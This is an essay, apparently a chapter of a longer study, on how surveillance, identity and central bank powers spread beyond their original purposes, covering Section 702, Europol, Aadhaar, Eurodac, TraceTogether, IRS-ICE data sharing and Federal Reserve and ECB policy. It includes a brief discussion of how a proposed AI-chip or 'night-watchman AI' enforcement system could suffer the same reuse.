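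Section 702 covers foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that lists the kinds of intelligence they want and sets rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching messages. The surveillance court reviews these rules but not the individual targets. The agencies can then order American phone and internet companies to hand over a target's communications. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that a target need not be a spy or a terrorist. The Director's office estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier.

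Foreigners write to Americans, so the agencies also collect Americans' messages. Lawyers call this incidental collection. The FBI can search its share, which comes from about 3 percent of the targets, for an American's name or email address without a warrant. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026) has the yearly totals:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
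|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 total is unusual because well over a million of the searches concerned possible victims of one foreign hacking campaign. The Record also lists searches that are harder to defend, on defendants in the 6 January 2021 Capitol attack, people at the 2020 George Floyd protests and a member of the House Intelligence Committee. Brookings attributes such misuse more to "confusion and incompetence than malice". The FBI had begun to tighten its procedures before Congress acted, so the 2024 law doesn't explain the whole decline.

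The totals also depend on what counts as a search. An FBI system let agents open a list of everyone in contact with a target and pick out one person's messages. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), the FBI did not record these as searches, and Justice Department lawyers learned of the function only around August 2024. In the Volokh Conspiracy's more sympathetic account (2026), nobody originally thought that narrowing a list was a new search, and the department later concluded that it was. Either way, the FBI decided for itself what a loosely defined term meant, and its interpretation excluded many searches from the safeguards and the statistics. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that most of these searches would probably have followed the rules anyway, but acknowledged that nobody has the data.

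Unlogged searches also make the official compliance figures less reliable, because reviewers can check only logged searches. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that 98.9 percent of the reviewed searches for Americans followed the rules.

### What Congress changed in 2024

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. An amendment requiring a warrant before searches for Americans failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The new law banned most searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crime, and required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every FBI search for an American. It also permanently banned collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, which the NSA had stopped doing in 2017.

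The same law expanded Section 702 in two ways. It added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence, and it widened the list of companies that must help with surveillance. The second change came after surveillance judges at two levels ruled that one unnamed business was not a "service provider" under the statute. Congress could have added only that type of business, reportedly data centres, but it covered almost anyone with access to equipment that carries communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. Senator Mark Warner promised to narrow the text later, but the narrower wording was dropped from that year's defence bill.

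PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) notes that the government says it has applied the wider definition only in the limited way it promised Congress. That promise is the source of the restraint, since the statute would allow much more. Congress voted for the expansion openly, so it was not mission creep, but the judges' ruling against the government led to a broader power than the one the government had lost.

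### The agencies' case for Section 702

The evidence that Section 702 is useful is much stronger than the evidence for the phone records programme. PCLOB's staff found that it contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, and that searches for Americans had helped avert several threats to life and infrastructure since 2023. The administration says the programme helped stop a planned attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. George Barnes, a former NSA deputy director, told CyberScoop that he disliked releasing such examples because they show adversaries what the agency can do. That is a fair concern, but withholding examples leaves the public to judge the programme by cases its supporters have chosen.

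The staff report is limited because the board lacked a quorum and never voted on it, and because most of its evidence concerns the collection of foreigners' messages, which few critics want to end. The dispute is about searching the collected messages for Americans' information without a warrant. The share of those searches that returned any Section 702 data fell from 38 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025. ODNI argues that an empty result can clear an innocent person. PCLOB's staff worry that agents now search too little because they fear punishment for mistakes, but they also report that searches involving politicians, journalists and religious groups rose from 227 to 839 in a year.

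### The lapse that did not stop collection

The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it to 12 June while members argued over the warrant. Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the intelligence agencies, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). On 11 June the House voted down an extension. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Section 702 lapsed the next day, for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008.

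Collection continued because the 2008 law provides that any order, authorisation or directive already issued under Section 702 "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, so the agencies can probably go on collecting until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that companies must still obey existing directives and are still protected from lawsuits. The court settled a similar question in 2008, when it enforced a directive issued under the temporary law of 2007 even though that law had expired. Without a renewal, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

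The certification has weakened the law's sunset clause by giving the agencies up to nine more months to win back the power after Congress let it expire. In June Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would return some of this surveillance to the president's authority, where it had been before 2008.

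The public cannot read the ruling that allows the programme to continue. The court reportedly held that the filter searches must count as searches, and the administration planned to appeal. The 2024 law requires important opinions to undergo declassification review within 180 days. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the deadline had passed without publication. On 24 November EPIC sued ODNI for the text.

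Congress had not renewed Section 702 by 4 December 2026. In November the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA asked for a renewal, and supporters hoped to attach one to the annual defence bill before Democrats take control of both houses in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, explained the hurry by predicting "a very different 702" if Congress waits, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Twenty-seven advocacy groups objected in a letter of 12 November. As of 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

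### Europol's large datasets

Europol, the EU's police agency, gets most of its data from national police investigations, which its analysts search for links across borders. Under its 2016 regulation, it could process personal data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. As police began seizing whole servers and phone networks, they sent Europol files before anyone had worked out which categories the people in them belonged to, and Europol kept the files.

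Unlike the NSA's programmes, this practice came before a regulator with real power over the agency. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who enforces privacy rules on EU bodies, opened an inquiry in 2019 and reprimanded Europol in September 2020. In January 2022 he ordered it to sort new data within six months or delete it, and gave it a year to deal with the data it already held. That month the Guardian reported that Europol held at least four petabytes, including data on a quarter of a million suspects and on many people who had only been in contact with them.

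Europol answered that complex investigations often take longer than six months, and that analysts can't tell who in a seized network is a suspect until they have analysed the data. The NSA had made a similar argument about phone records, but Europol's was better because its files came from actual investigations. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers, and by June 2023 Europol had reported 6,558 arrests worldwide and almost €900 million seized or frozen. These results show how valuable large datasets can be to the police, but not that Europol needed to keep unsorted data about bystanders for years.

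The European Commission had proposed a new regulation in December 2020, less than three months after the reprimand. Parliament and the member states' ministers agreed on it within weeks of the deletion order, and it took effect in June 2022. It gives Europol 18 months to sort new data, extendable to three years, and lets it keep using the older datasets if the countries that supplied them agree. The deletion order therefore lost most of its force within a year.

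The supervisor sued to annul the provisions on the older data, arguing that they retroactively legalised what he had found unlawful and undermined his independence. In September 2023 the EU's General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible because the provisions did not directly affect his legal position, so it did not rule on whether lawmakers may cancel a regulator's order in this way.

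## Identification and data systems put to new uses

Europol's unsorted files came from criminal investigations, but many of the databases that police and immigration officers now search were built to calculate pensions, allocate asylum claims or trace infections. Their use has usually spread more because reusing them saves money than because governments kept the new uses secret. Once a government has paid to register everybody, each further use costs very little, and refusing it looks wasteful.

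### How reuse spreads

Function creep in identification and data systems tends to involve coverage, linkage, a sympathetic exception and dependence. Coverage means that the system holds a record of nearly everyone in some population. It is the expensive part, and it attracts other users, such as tax inspectors, who would get little from a register full of gaps. Linkage means that a shared number or fingerprint lets officials find the same person in several files. Then somebody proposes a new use that hardly anyone would want to refuse, such as solving a murder. After that exception, the system is no longer strictly limited to its original purpose, and the next request can succeed with a slightly weaker justification. Dependence sets in when other agencies and businesses stop keeping their own alternatives, so that withdrawing the system would hurt the people it covers.

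The pressure to put files to new uses comes from others whose jobs the files make easier, so it doesn't require staff who want a bigger role. It also differs from functional spillover, since a pension office can do its job well even if the police never see its files.

### The Social Security number

In November 1936 the US government began giving workers numbers for one purpose, to track their earnings and calculate their pensions. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history in the Social Security Administration's journal, puts the cost of the first 35 million numbers at $5.7 million. Post offices did most of the work, and the programme's first regulation was a pledge of confidentiality.

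New uses began almost at once. State unemployment offices identified workers by the number, and some employers preferred applicants who already had one. The programme had planned to register only workers in the jobs it covered, but after a few months it gave a number to anyone who applied. The new uses had led to more people having numbers, which made the number more attractive for other purposes.

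In 1943 President Roosevelt issued Executive Order 9397, which told federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they set up a new system of permanent accounts for individuals. He noted in the order that some seventy million people already had a number, and gave "economy and orderly administration" as his reason. Agencies were slow to comply until computers made the number convenient in the 1960s. The Internal Revenue Service adopted it in 1962, and the military in 1969. From 1970 banks had to collect it from every customer.

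In 1971 a Social Security task force recommended a "cautious and conservative" position and advised against promoting the Social Security number as an identifier. Two years later a government report concluded that a national identifier was undesirable and that the number was unsuitable for that purpose. The Privacy Act of 1974 then barred government agencies from denying people benefits for withholding the number, but exempted older uses and any that a federal statute required. Congress later required it for food stamps (1977), for the adults in households applying for school lunches (1981) and for blood donors (1988).

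Congress voted for most of these uses, so few of them were mission creep. But it never voted on whether the country should have a national identifier, and the experts who considered that question had advised against one. In 2008, 65 years after Roosevelt's order, George W. Bush made federal use of the Social Security number optional. By then dozens of statutes and ordinary business required it, which also made it valuable to thieves. The Federal Trade Commission estimated at the time that as many as nine million Americans a year had their identities stolen.

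### Aadhaar

India's Aadhaar number covers more people than any other identity system. The government set up its issuing authority by executive decision in 2009 to stop fraud in welfare programmes, where officials drew rations for people who did not exist. Each twelve-digit number is linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Enrolment was voluntary, and it gave many poor people their only document that a bank would accept.

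India's Aadhaar identification system faced an early request for a new use that was hard to refuse. After the rape of a seven-year-old girl in Goa, the Central Bureau of Investigation asked for the fingerprints of everyone enrolled in the state, to compare with prints from the scene. A local court agreed, but in March 2014 the Supreme Court stopped the authority that runs Aadhaar from handing over anyone's biometrics without their consent.

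India's Aadhaar identity number still spread to other uses. Parliament did not pass the Aadhaar Act until 2016, when almost a billion people had already enrolled. Section 7 let the government demand the number from people claiming benefits. Section 57 let companies use it to establish identity for any purpose under a law or contract. By 2017 the government was requiring Indians to link the number to their tax records, bank accounts and mobile phones.

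On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the system by four votes to one but limited it. It kept the number compulsory for benefits and tax, but struck down the rules requiring it for bank accounts and phones and the part of section 57 that opened the system to private companies. It also cut the time the authority could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months. Justice Chandrachud, who dissented, thought the whole Act was invalid because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house can't block.

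Parliament restored some of what the Court had removed. A 2019 amendment deleted section 57 but let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who offer it voluntarily. Rules issued in 2020 allowed ministries to use it for "good governance", a broad term, and in January 2025 the government extended those rules to private bodies providing services in the public interest. Because of the ruling, a bank still can't legally turn away a customer for lacking the number. In practice, how freely customers can choose depends on how willing clerks are to accept other documents.

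### Eurodac

The EU built Eurodac, its fingerprint database for asylum seekers, to help determine which country must examine a claim. *Transforming Eurodac from 2016 to the New Pact* (Vavoula, 2021) shows how little the database held after it opened in 2003. Countries submitted the fingerprints of every applicant over 14 and people they caught crossing the external border irregularly. The database held no names, nationalities or dates of birth, and a search returned only a hit or no hit.

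*Regulation (EU) No 603/2013*, in force from July 2015, let police forces and Europol search Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, in cases of terrorism and other serious crime. Lawmakers justified this in the preamble by stating that the information "is necessary" for such investigations. Police first had to try national fingerprint files, other countries' files and the EU's visa database, and a separate authority had to confirm that the search was necessary in a specific case and likely to help substantially. Even so, police could now compare a crime-scene fingerprint with those of nearly every recent asylum seeker in Europe, while no comparable central file exists for EU citizens.

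The next extension concerned deportation. Fewer than 40 percent of the irregular migrants whom governments ordered to leave were doing so, partly because officials could not establish who they were. In 2016 the European Commission proposed using Eurodac to identify them. The preamble to the resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358*, cites a 2015 plan for "an extension of the scope and purpose of Eurodac". The law adds names, nationalities, facial images and copies of identity documents to the database. According to the European Parliament's *Eurodac Regulation*, countries must now collect biometric data from children aged six and over. The period for keeping data on irregular border-crossers rose from 18 months to five years.

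The new version of Eurodac started on 12 June 2026. eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters operation*, an announcement from the agency that runs the system, describes its links to a common identity store and a search portal that it shares with the EU's other border and security databases. Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU* reports 7.1 million sets of fingerprints in the 2025 statistics. A legal scholar who warned in 2017 that Eurodac had gone beyond its original purpose wrote on Oxford Law Blogs in 2025 that it now has "a multitude of purposes and functions".

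The EU's governments and the European Parliament have authority over Eurodac, and they approved each change by open vote. But the people in the database can't vote for either. Americans at least elected the legislators who kept extending the use of their Social Security numbers.

### TraceTogether

In Singapore, the expansion happened much faster and was partly reversed. In March 2020 the government released TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which other users had been nearby, to help health officials trace Covid-19 infections. Ministers said they would use the data only for contact tracing. According to The Vibes' *Singapore admits police can access contact tracing data*, take-up was slow at first but reached almost 80 percent of residents after those assurances and a decision to make the system compulsory for entering some public places.

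On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told parliament that the police could obtain "any data", including TraceTogether's, under the Criminal Procedure Code, or CPC (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day Balakrishnan (2021), the minister responsible for the programme, admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that he "had not thought of the CPC" when he gave his earlier assurance. His oversight doesn't explain everything, because several ministers had given blanket assurances since at least mid-2020, as an opposition speech published by the Workers' Party (2021) pointed out.

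Police gained access to the health system's data without anyone having decided to give it to them, because a general power to demand evidence applied to the new data and no law excluded it. The government apologised for the omission within days and brought an urgent bill to parliament on 1 February. According to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a summary from the government's digital office, the bill let police use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, regardless of any other law. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for officials who misused the data, and required the government to delete it once the system was no longer needed for the pandemic.

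During the debate, members of parliament pressed for more police access, asking to add molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. In his wrap-up speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Tan agreed that the data would help solve such crimes but refused to add them because they were less serious than the seven already listed. He also disclosed that the police had asked for the data only once, after a murder in May 2020, and had learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) reported that the police did not access the data between February and August 2021.

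The government deleted the data by 1 February 2024, except for data from the May 2020 murder case. *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the official notice, explains that the police will keep that data indefinitely in case somebody challenges the conviction. The police exception otherwise ended with the system. Singapore ended the system before dependence set in, which was easier because the app had no use once contact tracing stopped.

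### Tax and benefit records in American immigration enforcement

The US government has long wanted immigrants without legal status to pay income tax, and for decades the IRS assured them that it would keep their returns confidential. Congress made returns confidential in 1976, after Richard Nixon's White House tried to use them against opponents. Section 6103 of the tax code makes an exception for investigators of non-tax crimes, who must supply the taxpayer's name and address.

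In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE relied on an exception for criminal investigations, since ignoring a deportation order can be a crime. It then requested the addresses of 1.28 million people. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026) reports that the IRS matched 47,289 of them and admitted wrongly adding address details in under 5 percent of those cases. But in February 2026 a federal judge found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, according to Fortune (2026).

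On 24 February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. declined to restrict sharing under the IRS-ICE agreement itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). But on 8 September the same court upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had actually used, which processed requests in bulk without individual review. The judges answered the complaint that this hindered law enforcement by saying "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court," according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

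A separate order from Massachusetts bars ICE from using the addresses it has. The government asked the appeals court in Boston to lift the order (Shaw 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). At a hearing in October, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception would expose almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

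Benefit records had weaker protection than tax records. In July 2025 the health department agreed to give ICE access to data on about 79 million people in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for those on low incomes. Twenty states sued, and a judge in San Francisco blocked the sharing of their residents' data. In December he let ICE have basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical records, because he found that the law clearly authorised it. Tax and Medicaid records contain much the same addresses, but section 6103 sets exact conditions for releasing tax records, whereas immigration law gives ICE a broad claim to information held by other agencies.

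The Social Security number made some of this possible. In 2025 the administration connected an immigration-status database to Social Security records so that state officials could check voters' citizenship by number. That April it also had more than 6,000 living immigrants added to the file that banks and employers use to identify dead people's numbers. Because people need a valid number for work and banking, the government can punish them by cancelling it.

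### What limited reuse

Legal purpose limits worked best when they were specific and somebody could sue. Section 6103 of the tax code names the recipients, conditions and penalties, and judges have enforced it. But the IRS had already given taxpayer addresses to ICE, and the appeals court acknowledged that unlawful disclosures would probably be difficult or impossible to undo. A legislature can also remove the limit. In 1936 the Census Bureau declined to help register workers for Social Security because it had promised to use its information only for statistics. Congress suspended that confidentiality in 1942, and the bureau helped the army locate Japanese Americans for internment.

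Leaving data uncollected gave firmer protection for as long as it stayed uncollected. TraceTogether did not record location, so the police could not have used it to look up where a suspect had been. India's Aadhaar Act forbids the authority from recording religion, caste, income or medical history. The EU later added names and faces to Eurodac, but countries then had to collect the new data, which takes time and is hard to do in secret.

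Deletion protects people only if it happens on schedule, and those who hold the data usually have a reason to keep it longer. Singapore deleted its records because the statute required it and nobody had found another use for them. Eurodac's storage period for border-crossers, by contrast, more than tripled.

When data is stored only on each person's own device, police can still demand it, but they have to ask one person at a time. TraceTogether worked this way, and officers could order someone to produce a phone. ICE, by contrast, could send the IRS a list of 1.28 million names. Germany's two contact-tracing apps show the same difference. The official app matched contacts on the phones themselves, while the private Luca app stored restaurant guests' details centrally, in encrypted form. A federal law allowed the Luca data to be used only for tracing infections, but in late 2021 police investigating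 a death in Mainz had the local health office release it, and contacted 21 possible witnesses. Prosecutors later conceded that there was no legal basis for this. Police could not have done the same with the official app, even with legal authority, because it kept no central list of who had been where.

### Why an enforcer needs a system like this

Random inspections seldom catch rare violations. Suppose that ten out of a million laboratories make something forbidden each year. An inspectorate that visits a random one percent of them each year will catch an offender about once a decade. Sampling is good enough for a tax office, because fines deter most people and one missed cheat does little harm, but an enforcer against engineered plagues has to watch nearly all the laboratories nearly all the time. Almost all of its records will be about innocent people, and will be of interest to their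 competitors, their tax office and their police.

The narrowest systems would work like the early Eurodac. If founders can describe a violation exactly, the system can check for it and store only the matches. For example, it could compare each laboratory's DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences. MIRI's proposed agency could perhaps do something similar for AI chips by recording where they are without monitoring what most of them compute. This gets harder as the definition of a violation gets vaguer. The NSA kept phone records in bulk because analysts couldn't say in advance which links would matter, and an enforcer that had to recognise unfamiliar weapons could make the same argument for keeping everything.

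The night-watchman AI would need broader coverage than the other proposals, because it would have to detect anything from an invasion to a homemade virus. In a good year it would find no threats. The most complete record of human activity ever assembled would then seem unused to governments, and somebody would soon ask to use it for another purpose, such as finding a kidnapped child.

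## Central banks: new tools under an unchanged mandate

In an emergency, people ask for help from whoever can give it, whether or not that is the institution's job. They turn to a large database because it already holds the records, and to a central bank, which issues a country's currency and sets its short-term interest rates, because it can create money. If a central bank decides on a Sunday to lend a hundred billion dollars, the money can be available on Monday, while a legislature may need weeks to approve the same sum.

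The US Congress gave the Federal Reserve (the Fed) its present goals in 1977: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The European Central Bank (ECB) has had price stability as its main goal since it opened in 1998. Neither mandate has changed, but both banks now use tools that would have surprised the people who wrote them.

### Emergency lending

The Fed normally lends only to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, lets it lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed made 123 small loans under the section by 1936 and then none for about seventy years.

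In March 2008 the Fed lent roughly $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Kevin Warsh, then a Fed governor and now its chairman, recalled in *Commanding Heights* (2025) that the former chairman Paul Volcker thought the Fed had gone "to the very edge of its lawful and implied power". That September the Fed offered the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. The Treasury had no money for such rescues, and when it asked Congress for $700 billion, the House at first voted no. The Fed acted first because it could lend under Section 13(3) without anyone else's consent.

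In 2010 Congress limited lending under the section to programmes with "broad-based" eligibility, barred loans to insolvent borrowers, and required the Treasury Secretary's approval. The Fed later defined "broad-based" as at least five eligible borrowers.

The Fed was still able to use the section more widely in 2020 than in 2008, because these limits covered who must agree and how many may borrow, but not what kinds of borrower could take part. With the Treasury's approval, the Fed bought company bonds and offered credit to medium-sized firms, states and cities. Congress supplied $454 billion to cover possible losses, so the Fed had hardly escaped its principals' control. The offers of credit had more effect than the loans themselves. Only two borrowers, the state of Illinois and New York's transport authority, used the programme for states and cities. Jerome Powell put the peak of all the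 emergency loans at just over $200 billion in *Understanding the Fed's Balance Sheet*, a speech he gave as chairman in 2025.

In November 2020 the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, refused to let the programmes that relied on Congress's money run past the end of the year. The Fed publicly objected that the economy still needed them, but closed them. Congress then took back most of the unused funds and barred the Fed from restarting most of the same programmes. By October 2025 borrowers owed only about $4.2 billion on all the pandemic loans.

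### Asset purchases

The Fed's other new tool has been much harder to reverse. By December 2008 it had cut short-term interest rates almost to zero and could not stimulate the economy by cutting them much further, so it turned to buying huge quantities of long-term government and mortgage bonds, a policy called quantitative easing. The Fed pays for a bond by crediting the account that the seller's bank holds at the Fed, and the deposits in these accounts are called reserves. Heavy buying raises bond prices, which lowers yields and makes long-term borrowing cheaper.

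The law already allowed the Fed to buy such bonds, and for decades it had done so in small amounts to steer overnight interest rates. Buying more of them would be growth without a change of scope, like hiring more people to count the same centrifuges. But the Fed was now using the purchases to influence the price of long-term credit, which is a change in means. Its holdings changed as follows:

| Date | Fed's holdings |
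|---|---|
| 2006 | about $0.8 trillion |
| Early 2020 | $4.2 trillion |
| 2022 (peak) | about $9 trillion |
| July 2026 | $6.7 trillion |

The 2006 figure comes from remarks by Warsh reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). The other figures come from *Fed's Warsh says any balance sheet policy change won't be a surprise* (Derby, 2026).

This looks like a ratchet, though part of the growth has an innocent explanation. The Fed's assets have to match its liabilities, which include the dollar bills in circulation ($2.4 trillion in October 2025) and the government's account at the Fed (about $800 billion). Together these come to $3.2 trillion. Warsh estimated that the 2006 balance sheet, scaled up for economic growth, might be $2.5 to $3 trillion today, which would leave no room for bank reserves. The government could keep more of its cash in commercial banks, as it did before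 2008, but Warsh's benchmark would still leave very little room for reserves.

The remaining $3 trillion or so is the reserves, whose growth has become self-sustaining. Before 2008, banks kept few reserves and borrowed from one another overnight when they ran short. Now they hold large reserves, regulators expect them to have cash on hand, and the Fed controls interest rates by setting what it pays on those reserves. When reserves ran low in September 2019, overnight lending rates jumped. Other institutions had come to depend on the Fed's holdings, much as banks and employers came to depend on the Social Security number.

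The Fed stopped shrinking its holdings in late 2025 and almost immediately began buying again, at $40 billion a month. It described the purchases as technical, meant only to keep reserves ample. FinRegRag's *The Fed's QE—and the Claim of a Technical Adjustment* objects that buying on this scale blurs the difference between managing banks' cash and stimulating the economy. However, the Fed paused the purchases when it judged reserves sufficient, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September.

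### The line between monetary and economic policy

Monetary policy concerns the amount of money and credit in the whole economy and the interest rate on it. Fiscal policy covers taxing, spending and borrowing. EU lawyers use the broader term "economic policy" for fiscal policy and the other ways governments steer an economy. Monetary policy is kept separate for a democratic reason, since voters can remove a finance minister who gives money to the wrong people but can't remove a central banker.

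A policy's effects are a poor guide to whether a central bank has exceeded its mandate, because even an ordinary cut in interest rates helps people with mortgages and hurts people with savings. The bank's aims are not a much better guide, because it might buy government bonds either to prevent falling prices or to help the government borrow cheaply, and the trades would look identical. During the Second World War and for some years afterwards, the Fed held down the government's borrowing costs, until a 1951 agreement with the Treasury freed it to concentrate on inflation.

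It helps more to ask whether the central bank is choosing who gets credit, and to ask who pays if it loses money. Lending to one insurer does worse on this test than buying Treasury bonds, and buying mortgage bonds falls in between. The Fed kept buying mortgage bonds in 2021 while house prices were soaring, and critics accused it of favouring housing. Powell answered that the purchases were meant to ease credit generally and that their effect on housing was hard to determine. Even the Treasury bonds had a fiscal cost. When interest rates rose after 2022, the Fed paid banks more on their reserves than it earned on its bonds, and lost more than $200 billion. It will cover these losses by keeping profits that would otherwise have gone to the Treasury.

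The separation is clearer when each side uses its own money. In July 2026 the Fed's traders intervened to support the Japanese yen, but only as the Treasury's agent and with the Treasury's funds.

### The European Central Bank in court

In the euro area, the line between monetary and economic policy is a legal one, because the principle of conferral applies to the ECB too. The treaties give the ECB monetary policy and leave economic policy mostly to the member states. They also forbid the ECB to buy bonds directly from governments.

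In 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy might leave the euro, and demanded very high interest rates to lend to them. Governments could not agree quickly on a joint response large enough to calm investors. In July Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within the bank's mandate. In September the ECB announced that it would buy, without a preset limit, the bonds of countries that accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. Rates fell, and the ECB has never had to make such purchases.

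Peter Gauweiler, a conservative German politician, was among those who complained to Germany's constitutional court that the programme was economic policy. The German judges thought it probably was, and for the first time in their history they referred a question to the EU's Court of Justice. In June 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the programme. It accepted that the ECB had a monetary aim, which was to make its interest-rate decisions work in every euro country. The programme might also stabilise the euro area, but the court held that this indirect effect did not make it economic policy. The court also found that the ECB would not be financing governments, because it would buy bonds only from investors, under safeguards meant to keep governments from counting on the purchases. The German judges reluctantly accepted the ruling a year later.

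The second dispute concerned purchases that did happen. From March 2015 the ECB bought more than €2 trillion of public bonds to raise inflation, which was close to zero. Heinrich Weiss and other Germans sued, and in December 2018 the Court of Justice again ruled for the ECB. It reasoned that a central bank cannot influence inflation without affecting banks' lending and governments' borrowing costs, so a measure can have these foreseeable effects and still be monetary policy. The Court said it would intervene only if the ECB had made a manifest error.

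On 5 May 2020 the German constitutional court refused to follow that judgment, which it called "simply not comprehensible". It objected that the ECB had never shown that it weighed the monetary benefits against the economic costs, such as losses to savers and rising property prices, though it did not find that the ECB had financed governments. The German judges argued that if courts accept the ECB's stated aim and ignore the effects, the ECB can extend its own powers by choosing how to describe its aims. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB explained itself within three months.

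The German judges had a good point about the test, since an institution can nearly always find a monetary reason for buying bonds. Their remedy was harder to defend, because if every national court could overrule the EU's judges on such questions, the ECB might have to follow one policy in Germany and another in Italy. It is also unclear how a court would decide that low interest rates had hurt savers too much, since low rates work partly by making saving less attractive.

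The ECB responded to the ruling by supplying documents on its deliberations, the German government and parliament declared themselves satisfied, and the purchases continued. The ECB had already started a pandemic programme with looser limits on how much it could buy from each country, and it eventually expanded that programme to €1.85 trillion.

### Climate change and "inclusive" employment

In late 2020 the Fed joined a network of central banks and regulators that works on climate risks to the financial system. It left in January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, saying the network's work had broadened beyond the Fed's statutory mandate. Warsh saw the timing as proof that the Fed had been following political fashion both when it joined and when it left.

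*What Kevin Warsh's Confirmation Hearing Revealed About the Future of the Fed* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls the charge of mission creep at the Fed "somewhat overstated". Congress made the Fed a bank regulator, and the Fed mostly examined how banks account for climate risks when they lend, much as it examines their defences against hackers. Its consumer protection duties also came from Congress, so those who dislike them should ask Congress to repeal them. This is a strong defence of the Fed, but the ECB went further. In 2022 it began to favour companies with better climate records when buying corporate bonds, citing its secondary duty to support the EU's general economic policies. That meant choosing who got cheaper credit, though it stopped buying these bonds the next year.

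Warsh also objects to the Fed's 2020 description of maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal". He argues that the wording was a political gesture if it changed nothing, and that Congress should have had a say if it changed something. The second point is stronger, because "maximum employment" can be stretched and the Fed interprets it for itself. The 2020 framework also let inflation run above 2 percent for a while after periods when it had been too low.

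### Warsh's attempt to narrow the Fed

Warsh's broader argument is about what the Fed can do, and he expressly sets aside its motives. He supported the Fed's 2008 asset purchases as a crisis measure. He says the trouble began when the Fed announced another round in 2010, after the economy had started growing again; he resigned soon afterwards. Cheap finance, he argues, made it easier for Congress to spend, which left more debt and a more fragile economy, so the Fed had to do more in the next crisis. He calls this "economic imprinting".

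The first part of this chain is doubtful. Between 2022 and 2025 the Fed cut its holdings by $2.2 trillion and interest rates rose steeply, yet the federal deficit stayed around 6 percent of national income, so Congress evidently doesn't need low interest rates to borrow. The last part is more persuasive, since investors who have seen the Fed rescue a market twice will expect it to do so again.

Trump nominated Warsh to lead the Fed in January 2026, and he took office in May. Much of the retreat he wanted had already taken place under Powell. The emergency programmes had closed, the Fed had left the climate network, and in August 2025 it had dropped its policy of making up for low inflation. Its holdings had fallen from 35 percent of national income to just under 22 percent, still well above the 2006 level of about 6 percent. Powell maintained that the Fed's asset purchases had served its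 existing goals throughout, but conceded that "with the clarity of hindsight" it perhaps should have stopped buying sooner.

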